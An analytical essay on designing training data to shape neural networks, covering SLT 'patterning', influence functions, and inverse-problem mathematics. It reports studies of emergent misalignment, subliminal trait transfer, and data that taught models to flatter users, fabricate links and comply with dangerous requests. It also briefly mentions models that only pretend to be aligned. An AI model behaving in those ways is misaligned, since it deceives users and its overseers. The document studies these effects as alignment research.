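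The reported gains are probably somewhat optimistic. The researchers took their target from RM-Bench and also used it as the main test. They tried several targets and strengths before choosing one, and looked at RewardBench 2 while choosing, so neither benchmark is a fully independent check. They acknowledge this, and also that for such a large intervention the theory only suggests a direction, which they found to work by experiment.

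The result provides less evidence about internal structure than the small experiments do. The observables are losses on test questions, so the target describes behaviour. The researchers argue that averaging these losses over nearby weights makes them sensitive to how the model computes its scores. But they judged the retrained models by accuracy and did not check whether some internal mechanism for rewarding length had weakened or disappeared.

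Measuring the susceptibilities took about 2,000 hours on Nvidia B200 processors, and each new target needs another full round of training. Reusing the data weights for other models could spread that computation across them. The researchers trained two other Gemma 2 models on the reweighted data without measuring new susceptibilities. With the three-loss target, accuracy on Hard comparisons rose by 16.0 points in the 2-billion-parameter model and by 13.6 points in the 27-billion-parameter model. In Llama 3.1 8B, which has a different architecture, it rose by only 2.8 points, with a standard error of 1.6.

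## What the pairing adds to ordinary dataset engineering

Engineers were redesigning training data long before anyone called it the dual of interpretability. They delete bad documents, repeat good ones, write new ones, and retrain to see what happens. Patterning requires a lot of extra measurement, which is only justified if it offers something these methods lack. Wang and Murfet's work suggests four possible advantages.

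| Possible addition | What a designer could do with it | Evidence from SLT research |
|---|---|---|
| A target inside the network | Ask for a circuit or an algorithm instead of a test score | Demonstrated in small networks |
| A computed intervention | Solve for the data change instead of guessing it | Demonstrated, with some steps done by hand |
| A forecast of side effects | Find out before training what else the change will alter | Promised |
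| A test for unreachable targets | Find out before training that no available data will work | Promised |

### A computed intervention

Calculating which data to use is not new. Data selection with importance resampling (DSIR), which Xie and colleagues introduced in 2023, starts from a huge raw collection of text and a smaller sample of the kind of text the engineer wants. Each raw document gets a weight,

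weight = probability of its wording in the wanted text ÷ probability of its wording in the raw text,

and the engineer draws documents at random in proportion to these weights. LESS, which Xia and colleagues published in 2024, selects examples for fine-tuning. It estimates how each example would change the network's weights, and keeps the examples that would push them in the same direction as a few samples of the target task. Wang and Murfet cite both methods and say that such work usually aims at validation loss or benchmark scores, while patterning aims at internal structure.

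Datamodelling is a more direct approach that needs hardly any theory. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers retrain a network on many subsets of its data and fit a simple formula that predicts the output from the subset. Unlike a response matrix, this formula is based on real training runs, but retraining a large language model that many times would cost far too much.

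Patterning's own contribution here is the pseudoinverse, which lets a designer pursue several targets at once and corrects for data that affect more than one of them. In the reward-model experiment this correction amounts to very little arithmetic. Each training pair has three susceptibilities, one for each target loss, and the pseudoinverse gives the pair a score of the form

score = m₁χ₁ + m₂χ₂ + m₃χ₃.

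The three multipliers are the same for all roughly 75,000 pairs. They depend only on the target and on how much the three responses overlap. An engineer with three ordinary influence scores per pair could calculate multipliers the same way, so this part of patterning can be used without SLT.

### A target inside the network

Influence functions are a statistical tool from the 1970s. They estimate how some quantity φ would change if one training example counted slightly more:

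influence of example i on φ = −(∇φ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓᵢ.

Here ℓᵢ is the loss on the example, ∇ is the slope with respect to the weights, and H is the Hessian, a matrix describing how the training loss curves around the trained weights. φ is usually the loss on a test question. A neural network's loss is flat in some directions, so H has no inverse. The standard remedy is to add a little curvature in every direction and approximate the rest.

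Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, avoid the inverse altogether. They sample weights near the trained ones and compute

influence = −Cov(ℓᵢ, φ).

Bayesian influence functions, from a project Hoogland led, apply the covariance formula for susceptibilities to a single training example. Their target is usually a prediction. The reward-model experiment in *Patterning in Practice* also used losses on test questions as observables, so it is closer to Bayesian influence functions with a pseudoinverse than to an experiment on circuits.

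In a regular model with plenty of data, the two formulas nearly agree because the posterior's covariance matrix is close to H⁻¹. They give different answers for the observable that SLT researchers use to study an attention head, which is the rise in loss when the head's weights change. This observable has zero slope at a minimum of the loss, so the classical formula gives every training example an influence of exactly zero. The covariance can still be non-zero, as it was in the earlier one-weight model. SLT's clearest technical advantage over the classical method is therefore that sampling the posterior lets a designer target a component's complexity, which the classical formula misses.

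To test how well these covariances predict the effects of retraining, Kreer and colleagues trained small image classifiers on many random subsets of CIFAR-10, a standard set of tiny photographs, and checked whether the predicted losses on test images correlated with the real ones. Bayesian influence functions did about as well as EK-FAC, the leading approximation to the classical formula, but EK-FAC was around five times faster. In a similar test on Pythia-14M, a small language model, the Bayesian version did worse, which Kreer and colleagues attribute to the difficulty of sampling. On the largest Pythia models it ran about a hundred times faster than EK-FAC, but retraining those models to check its accuracy would have taken too much compute. Patterning uses the same kind of sampler on language models, so the weakness seen on Pythia-14M may affect it too.

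Using a target inside the network doesn't require SLT. Kowal and colleagues keep the classical formula but replace the loss on a test question with the strength of a concept. They represent the concept as a direction in activation space, such as one that separates evil-sounding answers from ordinary ones. The formula then ranks training examples by how much each would strengthen the concept.

They tested this by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B, a language model with seven billion parameters, on four datasets. Half of each dataset was harmless, and the other half contained misaligned opinions, bad medical advice, insecure code or faulty mathematics. For each of four attribution methods, they removed the highest-scoring examples, retrained, and had another language model rate how evil the new model's answers were. Concept Influence worked best on every dataset.

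It took about 1,170 seconds to score 1,000 examples. A crude shortcut, which only measures how far each example's activations point along the concept's direction, took 57 seconds and often did nearly as well as ordinary influence functions. *Patterning in Practice* needed roughly 97 seconds of processor time per training pair. The comparison is rough because the hardware and the number of targets differ, but patterning would have to be noticeably better to justify a gap that large.

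The two kinds of internal target suit different purposes. An activation direction with a label like "evil" has some connection with behaviour, though the label may be wrong. The complexity of an attention head, which has no such label, could help a designer control whether a circuit forms. Nobody has tried both on the same problem.

### Choosing documents by their content

The most impressive result so far in alignment by data design came without measuring the models' internal structure. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) suspected that language models learn how an AI assistant behaves partly from what people write about AI, much of which is gloomy. They trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on about 550 billion tokens. For one model, they filtered out most discussion of AI. For two others, they kept the original text and added synthetic news articles,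 research papers, science fiction and other documents, which made up about 1% of the total. These documents showed AI systems in high-stakes situations behaving well for one model and badly for the other.

They then asked each model questions about scenarios with two possible actions, one aligned and one misaligned. The synthetic documents covered situations similar to those in 2,671 of the questions. Another 1,503 questions, based on textbooks, had no matching documents.

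| Training data | Misaligned choices, matching documents | Misaligned choices, no matching documents |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Discussion of AI filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

The improvement on questions without matching documents shows that the model did more than memorise answers. The improvement also persisted after both models received the same fine-tuning. With a prompt asking for helpful, harmless and honest answers, the model trained on good examples chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. Training on those examples lowered the average score on seven capability benchmarks by at most four percentage points. Adding the documents only in the last tenth of base training gave most of the benefit, so a developer could try this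 without restarting base training.

These models are more than 2,000 times the size of the language model that Wang and Murfet retrained, and the idea behind the data can be stated in one sentence. The main weakness is that the test is a choice between two described actions, which is much easier than behaving well through a long task. A model might learn that AI characters pick the nicer option without acquiring a lasting disposition to do so itself. Reading the trained network might help distinguish these two cases.

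After fine-tuning, the model trained on stories of badly behaved AI surprisingly chose misaligned actions less often than the ordinary model did. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to a bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier to remove in later training. A good forecasting method should have predicted this sort of effect.

### A forecast of side effects

In principle, the patterning equation provides such a forecast. Once a designer has chosen a data change dh, she can multiply it by a larger response matrix that has extra rows for everything she wants to leave alone. If the product predicts a large change in one of these, she can add it to the target with a value of zero and solve again. Wang and Murfet hope this will allow "surgical" changes to some of a model's responses without disturbing the rest, though they describe such applications as prospective.

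The published experiments checked for side effects only after retraining. The bracket experiment came closest to a real forecast, but its prediction was about the intended effect, not a side effect, and was partly wrong.

Goodfire, a company that builds interpretability tools, has published a more direct test. Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, predict what a language model will learn from preference data, which consists of pairs of answers with one marked as better. They do not use SLT. They run both answers through a model and use a sparse autoencoder to record which features are active. The forecast then takes three steps:

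1. Group features that tend to be active together, so that each group roughly represents a concept such as refusing a request.
2. Group the answer pairs by which concepts appear in either answer, ignoring which answer people preferred.
3. Within each group of pairs, measure how much more often a concept appears in the preferred answers than in the rejected ones, and subtract the same difference for all the other pairs.

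Suppose refusals appear in 30% of the preferred answers in some group and in 50% of the rejected ones, a difference of −20 points. If the difference elsewhere is +10 points, subtracting it gives a score of −30 points, and the forecast is that training will make refusals rarer in that context. The subtraction matters because preferred answers are often longer, which makes many features more common in them everywhere.

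Bhalla and colleagues tried this on Llama-3.1-8B and Dolci, an open dataset with about 260,000 pairs. They trained the model by direct preference optimisation (DPO), which raises the probability of preferred answers relative to rejected ones, and compared its answers before and after. The forecasts accounted for about 90% of the variation in how much different concepts changed (R² = 0.9). A second version, which starts from particular kinds of prompt, had an R² of 0.58. Many of those kinds made up only about 0.1% of the data.

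The forecasts revealed some real problems. In one part of Dolci, the preferred answers complied with dangerous requests that the rejected answers refused, and training on the dataset did make models less likely to refuse such requests. Other groups of pairs taught the model to flatter people who asked nonsensical physics questions, or to add links, nearly all of them made up, to answers on sensitive topics.

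The 0.9 is impressive, but the forecasting task was fairly easy. DPO makes a model's answers more like the preferred ones, so a concept more common in preferred answers should become more common after training. The test prompts also came from Dolci itself, so the result is little evidence of how well the method works on unfamiliar inputs, where alignment researchers most need forecasts. Goodfire also has a commercial interest in the method, which it is building into Silico, its platform for developers. Goodfire's post announcing the research, *Predictive Data Debugging*, gives the 0.9 prominently and leaves out the 0.58.

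The fixes worked less well than the forecasts. The most successful fix subtracts a penalty from the reward whenever an answer shows an unwanted concept. It fairly consistently restored refusals of harmful requests in models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. But when the researchers targeted one formatting habit, such as bold text, they usually changed others too, such as emoji and tables. Of the four context-specific behaviours they tried to remove, only the made-up links fell by a statistically reliable amount. Researchers can therefore use the method to predict much of what a model will learn from a dataset, but they have not yet used it to predict the side effects of changing what the model learns.

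Goodfire's long-term aims overlap with patterning. Its *Intentionally designing the future of AI* contrasts "intentional design", in which interpretability guides what a model learns from each example, with the usual cycle of training, testing and adjusting. It lists patterning among its inspirations and acknowledges that current techniques shape only relatively simple behaviours. The company hopes that developers will one day describe a model in plain language and work out which data would produce it, which is the problem of data design. For now, many of its techniques change the reward or the model's activations during training rather than the data.

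Goodfire is ahead of the SLT group in published evidence on side effects. The SLT equation could predict changes in circuits as well as in answers, but someone has to write down the prediction before training and compare it with the result.

### A test for unreachable targets

The fourth possible addition, and the most distinctive, is a way to predict which structures the available data can't produce. If the response matrix shows no coupling between a wanted structure and any of those data, reweighting them should not produce it, at least through small changes. No experiment has yet made such a prediction and then confirmed it by trying to produce the structure.

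Such a test would be useful, as Bhalla and colleagues' work on sycophancy shows. They tried to make their model less sycophantic in general by applying increasingly heavy penalties to flattery. This only brought sycophancy back to roughly its level before DPO, and high penalties worsened the model's general performance. They concluded that, apart from the physics examples, Dolci contained too little information about sycophancy for their methods to use. They learned this by training several models, but with a reliable calculation they could have known it at the start.

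The calculation might not be reliable enough, because random error makes a measured coupling slightly different from zero even when the true value is zero. If an engineer measures a coupling of 0.01 with a standard error of 0.02, she can't tell whether the target is unreachable or just needs a lot of data. Influence scores can also be arranged in a matrix with one row per test question, and the same algebra would reveal combinations of answers that the data cannot change. The idea could therefore be valuable without giving SLT much of an advantage.

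### Effects that do not show in the data

People can read training data, or have a language model read it for them, so the case for measuring a network's response is strongest where reading the data is a poor way to predict its effect.

In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models to write insecure code without warning the user. The models then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. When the users in the training data said they needed insecure code for a computer security class, this broad misalignment did not appear. The code was just as insecure, so the code alone did not determine what the model learned. Kowal and colleagues review later work that found the same effect with other models and other data, such as bad medical advice. This work also found directions in activation space that seem to represent the misalignment.

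This only moderately supports measuring networks, because a careful reader would have noticed the insecure code or bad advice and could have removed it without knowing how far the damage would spread. But Kowal and colleagues report that some of the bad examples did more harm than others, so a label of "good" or "bad" is not enough to rank them.

Bhalla and colleagues ran into a more realistic difficulty with Dolci. They searched for text patterns typical of some questionable fan fiction and deleted the matching examples, but DPO still made the model somewhat more likely to write it. They found much more of this material in the data from an earlier stage of training, and suspect that related examples in the preference data were strengthening what the model had already learned. This fits the earlier point that deleting a few documents does little to remove a pattern that runs through much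 of the data.

Subliminal learning is the strongest case for the pairing. In a 2025 paper of that name, Cloud and colleagues gave a "teacher" model a trait, such as a fondness for owls, and had it write sequences of numbers. They then trained a copy of the original model on the numbers, and this "student" became fonder of owls, although the numbers never mentioned them. The effect generally did not appear when the teacher and student came from different base models.

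A simplified calculation shows how this can happen. Let δ be the small change in weights that gave the teacher its trait, and let J be the matrix that says how the outputs change when the weights change. On any input, the teacher's output differs from the student's by about Jδ. If the student takes one small training step to reduce the squared difference, its weights change by

η JᵀJδ,

where η is the step size. To see whether this moves the student towards the teacher, multiply it by δ:

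δᵀ(η JᵀJδ) = η |Jδ|².

This can't be negative, so the student moves towards the teacher or, at worst, sideways, whatever the inputs are about. The argument works because the teacher and student started from the same weights and so have the same J. A student that started from different weights has a different J, so the numbers may not pass the trait to it.

The same dataset can therefore transmit a trait to one network and not to another. Inspecting the data alone could not reveal this, so a designer has to examine the data together with the network that will learn from it. This is a good argument for measuring a network's responses to data, but both influence functions and susceptibilities do that. Subliminal learning would also give the SLT group a good test of whether susceptibilities measured in the original model can pick out the numbers from the owl-loving teacher.

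### Whether somebody could have guessed the data

A sceptic can still doubt that patterning has achieved anything new, because in the induction experiment someone who knew about the circuit could have reweighted repeated phrases by hand.

The bracket experiment is a better answer to the sceptic, because the susceptibilities gave the right direction beforehand, while common practice might have suggested the opposite. With more almost nested strings in the training data, all 100 networks learned Equal-Count. This is easy to explain afterwards, but an engineer could reasonably have expected the extra strings to make networks check nesting more carefully. Engineers often add near misses to teach a network a distinction, and an almost nested string is a near miss for Nested.

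A sceptic can still reasonably reply that Wang and Murfet already had the examples an ordinary engineer would need. To calculate the susceptibilities, they first had to sort the existing networks by testing them on strings where the rules disagree. An engineer with those strings could have labelled them correctly and added them to the training data. Patterning would be more useful where nobody can supply such examples, as with a model that only pretends to be aligned. But applying the bracket method there would require both honest and deceptive trained models, and some way to tell which was which.

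## Where the comparison with inverse problems holds and where it fails

Wang and Murfet describe patterning as an inversion, and Hoogland uses the same word for alignment as a whole. Mathematicians have spent more than a century studying how to work backwards from effects to causes and have good methods for the difficulties that come up. How useful those methods are for training data depends on how far the comparison holds.

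### Recovering a cause

*Introduction to Regularization and Learning Methods for Inverse Problems* (Bednarski and Roith, 2025) defines an inverse problem as recovering an unknown quantity from observations, given the forward process that produced them. One of its examples is computed tomography. A scanner sends X-rays through a body from many directions and measures how much each beam weakens. Physicists understand this forward process well, and they know that the weakening depends on the total density along the beam's path. The inverse problem is to work out the density at every point from these totals.

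A body might have only four cells, arranged two by two, with one beam along each row and each column. Suppose the densities total 3 and 7 along the rows and 4 and 6 along the columns. They could be 1 and 2 in the top row and 3 and 4 in the bottom row, or 0 and 3 in the top row and 4 and 3 in the bottom row. Another beam through the top-left and bottom-right cells would distinguish these cases, because those cells total 5 in the first and 3 in the second. If a faulty detector gave a reading of 8 instead of 7 for the bottom row, no densities would fit, because the rows would add up to 11 and the columns to 10.

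In 1902 the French mathematician Jacques Hadamard introduced the idea of a well-posed problem, which mathematicians now define by three conditions:

1. A solution exists for every possible observation.
2. The solution is unique.
3. The solution is stable, meaning that it changes continuously with the observation.

A problem that fails any of these is ill-posed. The four-cell scan fails the first two. Working out a rate from a running total, such as a car's speed from the distance it has travelled, fails the third. If the recorded total contains a ripple of height 0.01 that repeats 100 times per unit of time, the ripple is almost invisible in the total but puts an error of up to 6.3 into the rate. A faster ripple of the same height causes an even larger error.

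According to *Inverse Problems in Classical and Quantum Physics* (2009), problems that go from cause to effect are usually well-posed, while those that go from effect to cause usually aren't. This rule is more useful than Hadamard's conclusion, reported in the same work, that only problems motivated by physical reality are well-posed. A physical origin isn't enough to make a problem well-posed, since tomography has one and is still ill-posed.

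### Designing a cause

A patient in a scanner has one actual set of densities, so a reconstruction that differs from it is wrong even if it fits every measurement. An engineer designing an aeroplane wing can accept any shape with low enough drag, because there is no original to recover. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) call this second task inverse design and treat it separately from inverse problems in their chapter of *Artificial Intelligence for Science in Quantum, Atomistic, and Continuum Systems*.

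*Harnessing AI for Inverse Partial Differential Equation Problems* (2026), by contrast, classes inverse design as a branch of inverse problems, and *Structural engineering from an inverse problems perspective* (2021) argues that designing a building's structure is an inverse problem. Whether design is called an inverse problem matters less than the difference in what counts as success.

The usual recipe for inverse design, as given in *Generative Inverse Design with Abstention via Diagonal Flow Matching* (2026), is to choose the design x that minimises

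mismatch between f(x) and the target + penalty on x.

Here f is a simulator that calculates how a design will perform, and the penalty can cover engineering constraints. Data design has the same form, with the dataset as x and training as f. Reading a network is more like tomography, because the network runs a particular algorithm and a researcher can be wrong about which one. The two problems that the SLT group pairs are therefore of different kinds.

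### Measurement error and regularisation

Hadamard's conditions of existence, uniqueness and stability can each fail in the patterning equation. The available data may be unable to produce the target, many data changes may produce it equally well, and a weak coupling may magnify small errors. The pseudoinverse handles existence and uniqueness in the standard way, by returning what Bednarski and Roith call the minimal-norm solution, but it does not address stability.

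In the earlier diagonal example, the second structure responds at a rate of 0.1, so the designer plans to use 10 units of its probe for a change of 1. If the true rate is 0.05, she gets a change of 0.5, and if it is 0.15, she gets 1.5. The same 0.05 error in the first structure's rate of 2 would shift the result by only 0.025, because that plan uses half a unit.

The pseudoinverse can give a badly wrong answer for the third structure, which doesn't respond at all. If the measured rate is exactly 0, the pseudoinverse solution uses none of the third probe. If noise makes the measured rate 0.01, the solution uses 100 units of that probe, even though it has no effect.

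In tomography, the forward process comes from physics and the errors are in the observations. Bednarski and Roith point out that inverting a finite matrix is always continuous in the observations, although it can still greatly amplify errors. In patterning, the designer chooses the target, so the target contains no error, but the matrix is an estimate. The pseudoinverse can jump when an error in the matrix turns a zero coupling into a tiny one, so the designer has to worry about stability even with a finite matrix.

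The best-known remedy is Tikhonov regularisation, which *Existence, uniqueness and stability of solutions of generalized Tikhonov-Phillips functionals* (2011) traces to work by Tikhonov and Phillips in 1962 and 1963. Instead of getting as close as possible to the target at any price, the designer minimises

(distance from the target)² + r × (size of the data change)²,

where r sets the strength of the penalty. For a structure that responds at rate s and a target of 1, the answer is s/(s² + r) units of its probe. With r = 0.01 and s = 0.1, that is 5 units, half the original plan, and she now expects a change of only 0.5. In return, the plan depends much less on the measurement. Suppose the true rate is 0.1 but she may have measured it wrongly:

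| Measured rate | Plan without penalty | Resulting change | Plan with penalty | Resulting change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 20 | 2 | 4 | 0.4 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 1 | 5 | 0.5 |
| 0.15 | 6.7 | 0.67 | 4.6 | 0.46 |

With this penalty, she never plans to use more than 5 units, whatever rate she measures. Given the false reading of 0.01 for the third structure, she uses about 1 unit instead of 100, and the plan for the first structure barely changes. But regularisation doesn't reveal the true rate. If she uses 5 units and the rate is really 0.05 or 0.15, the change will be 0.25 or 0.75, which is the same percentage error as before.

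Wang and Murfet's equation has no such penalty. Adding one would be easy, but choosing r is harder. Bednarski and Roith show that when the noise and the prior belief about the unknown are both Gaussian, r is the variance of the noise divided by the variance of the prior belief. Someone reconstructing a scan can base that belief on what bodies are normally like. A designer of training data isn't trying to recover a hidden dataset, so her penalty expresses a preference instead, perhaps for small changes (where the linear equation is more accurate) or for data that are cheap to collect.

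### One matrix with two roles

Reading trained weights does not recover the training data, so data design cannot be its inverse. The response matrix also has a different role in each task. A researcher reading a network uses the matrix as the observation, like the beam totals in an X-ray scan, and tries to infer the network's algorithm. In data design, the unknown is the data, and the matrix is the forward process, like the physics of X-rays.

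Strictly inverting training would mean recovering a network's training dataset from its weights, and neither task does this. This is a difference in kind, so better measurements won't remove it. It doesn't affect the patterning equation, which doesn't depend on the two tasks being inverses. But it means a theorem about reconstructing causes from observations may have no useful counterpart in data design.

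### What it means to have several answers

If two algorithms fit the same response matrix, a researcher reading the network doesn't know which one it runs. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues quote a similar warning from Watanabe, who writes that inspecting the parameters of a singular model cannot show whether it has learned what its designer intended, because the parameters have no unique role.

Having several answers mostly helps a designer. *Constitutive Priors for Inverse Design* (2026) describes the same situation in engineering, where different arrangements of material can respond indistinguishably to a load. Engineers can then choose among them by adding requirements, such as ease of manufacture. A data designer could likewise prefer the reweighting that is easiest to carry out or easiest for people to check.

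The exception is that datasets with the same measured effects can have different unmeasured ones. Suppose two probes each raise a wanted structure by 1 per unit, and the second also raises an unwanted structure by 3 per unit. The target is to raise the wanted structure by 1. If the matrix has a row only for the wanted structure, the pseudoinverse gives half a unit of each probe, and the unwanted structure rises by 1.5. If the matrix also has a row for the unwanted structure, with a target of zero, the pseudoinverse gives one unit of the first probe and none of the second, so the unwanted structure does not rise.

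A designer can usually add many more rows. The reward-model experiment had three observables and 74,508 training pairs, so there were at least 74,505 independent ways to change the weights with no predicted effect on the observables. She could hold a thousand more things fixed and still have many ways to change the weights. She can add a row for any side effect she thinks of, but those nobody thinks of will still be left out. An engineer designing a wing can also overlook side effects. She can test a prototype in a wind tunnel under roughly the conditions it will meet, but nobody can yet test a language model on every kind of input it will meet.

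### A map that changes during training

A scanner's physics is the same for every patient, but a response matrix describes one set of weights. Patterning applies findings from a finished network to a new one that starts from random weights.

A toy network with one weight, w, shows what can go wrong. Its loss is (w² − 1)², which has two valleys, at −1 and +1, with a hill between them at 0. New data subtract h × w from the loss, tilting it down to the right. If the trained network is in the left valley, a linear approximation predicts that the bottom of that valley moves right by 1/8 per unit of h. A tilt of h = 0.5 should therefore shift the weight from −1 to about −0.94, which is close to the exact answer of −0.93.

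Suppose a new network starts at w = −0.1 and is trained on the tilted loss. Without the tilt, gradient descent would take it to the left valley. With a tilt of 0.5, the loss slopes down to the right at the starting point, and the network ends up near +1. The measurement correctly described the old network but did not show that the new one would find the other solution.

In the toy model, the tilt needed to send this network to the right also depends on when the designer applies it. At the start of training, any tilt above about 0.4 is enough. Once the network has settled in the left valley, the designer needs a tilt of 1.54, at which point that valley disappears.

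Researchers could in principle close this gap by measuring the response at several points in an earlier run, or in the new network as it trains, and choosing the data for each stage accordingly. The difficulty is the amount of compute this requires. Wang and Murfet count about 40 million forward passes to measure one checkpoint of their small language model for a map of its tokens, nearly three times as many as they needed to train the model. Ten such measurements would take as many forward passes as about 27 training runs.

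They hope to intervene only during short critical periods, after which the ordinary data might be enough to finish the job. Structure in language models seems to form on a logarithmic time scale, so they suggest spacing the interventions the same way, with long gaps late in training.

Engineers have a similar problem when each simulation takes a lot of computation. They often run a limited number of simulations, fit a fast approximate model to the results, and use that model to search for a design. The response matrix serves much the same purpose in patterning, but so far it has come from networks that were already trained, which is like fitting the fast model to simulations of wings already in service.

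### One dataset, many outcomes

The bracket networks showed that one dataset can lead to different rules, depending on the seed and the order of the examples. The forward map therefore outputs a probability distribution.

In the toy landscape, suppose the starting weights follow a bell curve centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 0.2. Without new data, half of the networks end up in each valley. A tilt of 0.5 moves the dividing line from 0 to about −0.13, so 74% of the networks end up in the right valley. To raise that share to 99%, the designer needs a tilt of about 1.46, which is nearly enough to remove the left valley.

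Tomography also involves randomness, but the randomness is in the measurements, and averaging repeated scans of the same patient reduces it. Although averaging over many training runs gives a better estimate of how often each solution appears, it does not make the next run more predictable. Fixing the seed and the order of the examples makes a run repeatable, but any change to the data still changes the sequence of updates, and that alone may lead the network to a different solution.

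A designer can partly get round this by making the probability her target. Raising the share of Nested networks to 99% is still an inverse design problem, and she can use the response matrix to look for data that would do it. If networks are cheap to train, she can also train several and keep a good one. At a 74% success rate, four networks give her a 99.5% chance of at least one success, though she still needs a way to recognise it. For a developer who can afford only one run of a very large model, the problem differs in kind from tomography, because even a perfect design leaves some chance of the wrong result.

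### Large changes to the data

The patterning equation is exact only for infinitely small changes, but real interventions have to be large enough to notice. Wang and Murfet suspect that this is why one of their redesigned bracket datasets lowered an LLC they had meant to raise. The natural fix is to measure again after each step, as in the earlier one-weight example.

In the toy landscape, repeated measurement works well inside a valley and gives a warning near its edge. As the tilt grows from 0 to 1.5, the response of the finished network rises more than sevenfold, from 0.125 to about 0.92 per unit. The designer can infer from this rise that the valley is nearly gone, but not where the network will go next. The answer is obvious in the toy landscape because there is only one other valley, but a real network may have a vast number of them.

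The gap can therefore be repaired for adjustments to an existing solution. A jump to another solution requires information about that solution, which Wang and Murfet had when they measured the response at both Nested and Equal-Count.

These difficulties also arise in inverse design in engineering. *Harnessing AI for Inverse Partial Differential Equation Problems* describes the landscapes engineers search as typically highly non-convex. Small changes in a design can have complicated effects, so the landscape can have many separate valleys. The search can also end in a different place if it starts from a different design. In these respects, data design is a hard case of a familiar problem, and comparing it with linear problems such as tomography is misleading.

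### When the network produces its own data

The equations so far assume that the designer supplies the data, but in reinforcement learning the network generates its own. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues, 2026) extends SLT to this case. The network's weights define a policy, which is a rule for choosing actions. The paper replaces the loss with regret, which is how far the policy's expected reward falls short of the best possible. The data are trajectories, records of what the agent saw and did, and their probabilities depend on the weights.

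Elliott and colleagues trained agents to move a mouse to a piece of cheese on an 11-by-11 grid. In some episodes the cheese is on a random square, and in the rest it is in the top-left corner. At first, a typical agent moves up or left at random. Later it heads for the corner, passing through the cheese if the cheese is on the way. Finally it goes straight to the cheese, wherever the cheese is. The average estimated LLC was about 28 in the first stage, 126 in the second and 329 in the third.

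The designer controls the share of episodes in which the cheese is placed randomly. If this share is zero, the agent learns to go to the corner and goes there even when the cheese is elsewhere. If the share is above zero, the best policy is to go to the cheese, but an agent whose training stops during the second stage still goes to the corner. In one run with a share of 60%, the agent would still have gone to the corner if training had stopped at step 2,000.

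This small system has a measurable map from the designer's choices to the course of training. For the change from the first stage to the second, Elliott and colleagues fitted the formula

steps ≈ −180 + 688 × share + 15.1 × horizon,

where the horizon measures how far ahead the agent values rewards. The fit is very close (R² = 0.993). Raising the share by 10 percentage points delays the change by about 69 steps. Elliott and colleagues also say that a larger share gives the agent more incentive to leave the first stage, so a designer who reasoned from incentives alone might have expected an earlier change.

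The formula covers only a narrow range of settings. In two of the twelve tested combinations of share and horizon, the agents never entered the second stage, so there was no change for the formula to predict.

One way to restore the separation between input and output is to treat the environment and the reward as the input, with the agent's trajectories as an intermediate step inside the forward map. Elliott and colleagues propose using patterning here by measuring how the posterior responds to small changes in the reward or the starting positions, then solving for a useful change. They have not tried it. Their main theorem also needs a condition on the environment, which holds if actions have fully predictable results and some available policy is optimal. How the posterior relates to gradient descent in this setting is still open.

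Redefining the input repairs the equation, but the designer loses direct control over the training examples, which is a difference in kind. She can no longer weight every example in advance. She can give extra weight to good behaviour when it occurs, but this achieves nothing if the agent never produces it. Instead of writing the missing example herself, as she could in ordinary training, she may have to change the environment so that the agent finds the behaviour by itself, perhaps by starting some episodes with the mouse next to the cheese.

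Estimating a new policy's regret from an old policy's trajectories can also be statistically unreliable. Elliott and colleagues multiply each trajectory's regret by the ratio of its actions' probability under the new policy to their probability under the old one. If the new policy gives each action in a trajectory a probability of 0.55 and the old one gave it 0.5, the ratio after 100 actions is 1.1¹⁰⁰, or about 13,800. One trajectory can then outweigh all the others. The usual remedy is to collect fresh trajectories often, so that the old and new policies stay close.

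### Laser chemistry and developing embryos

Wang and Murfet make two scientific comparisons of their own. One is with coherent control, in which physicists and chemists steer molecules with light. They first shine weak light on a molecule to find which of its modes respond, then drive those modes with strong laser pulses, for example to break a particular bond. Patterning also starts with a weak test, then pushes strongly in the same direction.

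The comparison holds better for the calculation than for the experiments. Molecules of a compound are alike, so a response measured in some reliably predicts the response of the rest, but networks trained from different seeds can differ in the respect the designer cares about. A chemist also works with vast numbers of molecules and may be satisfied if most break in the right place, whereas a developer may have only one large model. Wang and Murfet plan to test and push the same network as it trains, which would be closer to the laser experiments.

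Their other comparison is with morphogens, chemicals that guide the development of an organism. A small change in a cell's chemical surroundings at the right moment can determine which developmental path it takes. This describes path dependence much better than coherent control does. The toy network behaves the same way, since a small tilt is enough early on but a much larger one is needed later.

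But a linear equation is also least reliable at a fork, so the morphogen comparison supports careful timing more than it supports the pseudoinverse. Cells have also evolved machinery for responding dependably to morphogens, while networks have no such machinery for responding to a designer's data.

Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues prefer to compare AI development with industrial chemistry. A chemical engineer controls the ingredients and conditions and can predict the product from the theory of reaction rates. An AI engineer controls the data, architecture and optimiser and can predict the model's loss from scaling laws, which are formulas relating loss to model size, data and computing power. The researchers note that the comparison fails because the AI engineer doesn't know in advance exactly what properties the product will have.

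The morphogen comparison is the easiest of the three to test, since it implies that the same change in data should have different effects at different times. The published patterning experiments don't test this, because they all fixed the data in advance. Tice and colleagues got most of the benefit of their documents about well-behaved AI by adding them only late in base training, so at least that behaviour could still be shaped at that stage.

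## Whether data can be designed without first reading the network

Wang and Murfet conclude that interpretability lets people read the structures inside a network, and that patterning provides "the complementary ability to write them". The experiments suggest that the two abilities depend on each other only partly. Patterning depends heavily on reading when the target is a structure inside the network, and much less when the target is a test score. People can read a network without designing data, but designing data gives them a way to test their reading that they otherwise lack.

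### What the designer has to know first

The target in the patterning equation is a list of changes in measured quantities, so a designer who wants a more honest model can't specify the target until she knows which quantities represent honesty.

In the induction experiment, Wang and Murfet knew what the second component stood for because earlier researchers had already found the circuit and matched it to the component. They could have misread the component from the numbers alone. In a text sample they print, the tokens with the strongest scores belong to rare biological terms. These terms score strongly only from their second appearance, which suggests that the component doesn't track technical vocabulary, but a hasty reader could miss this and conclude that it does.

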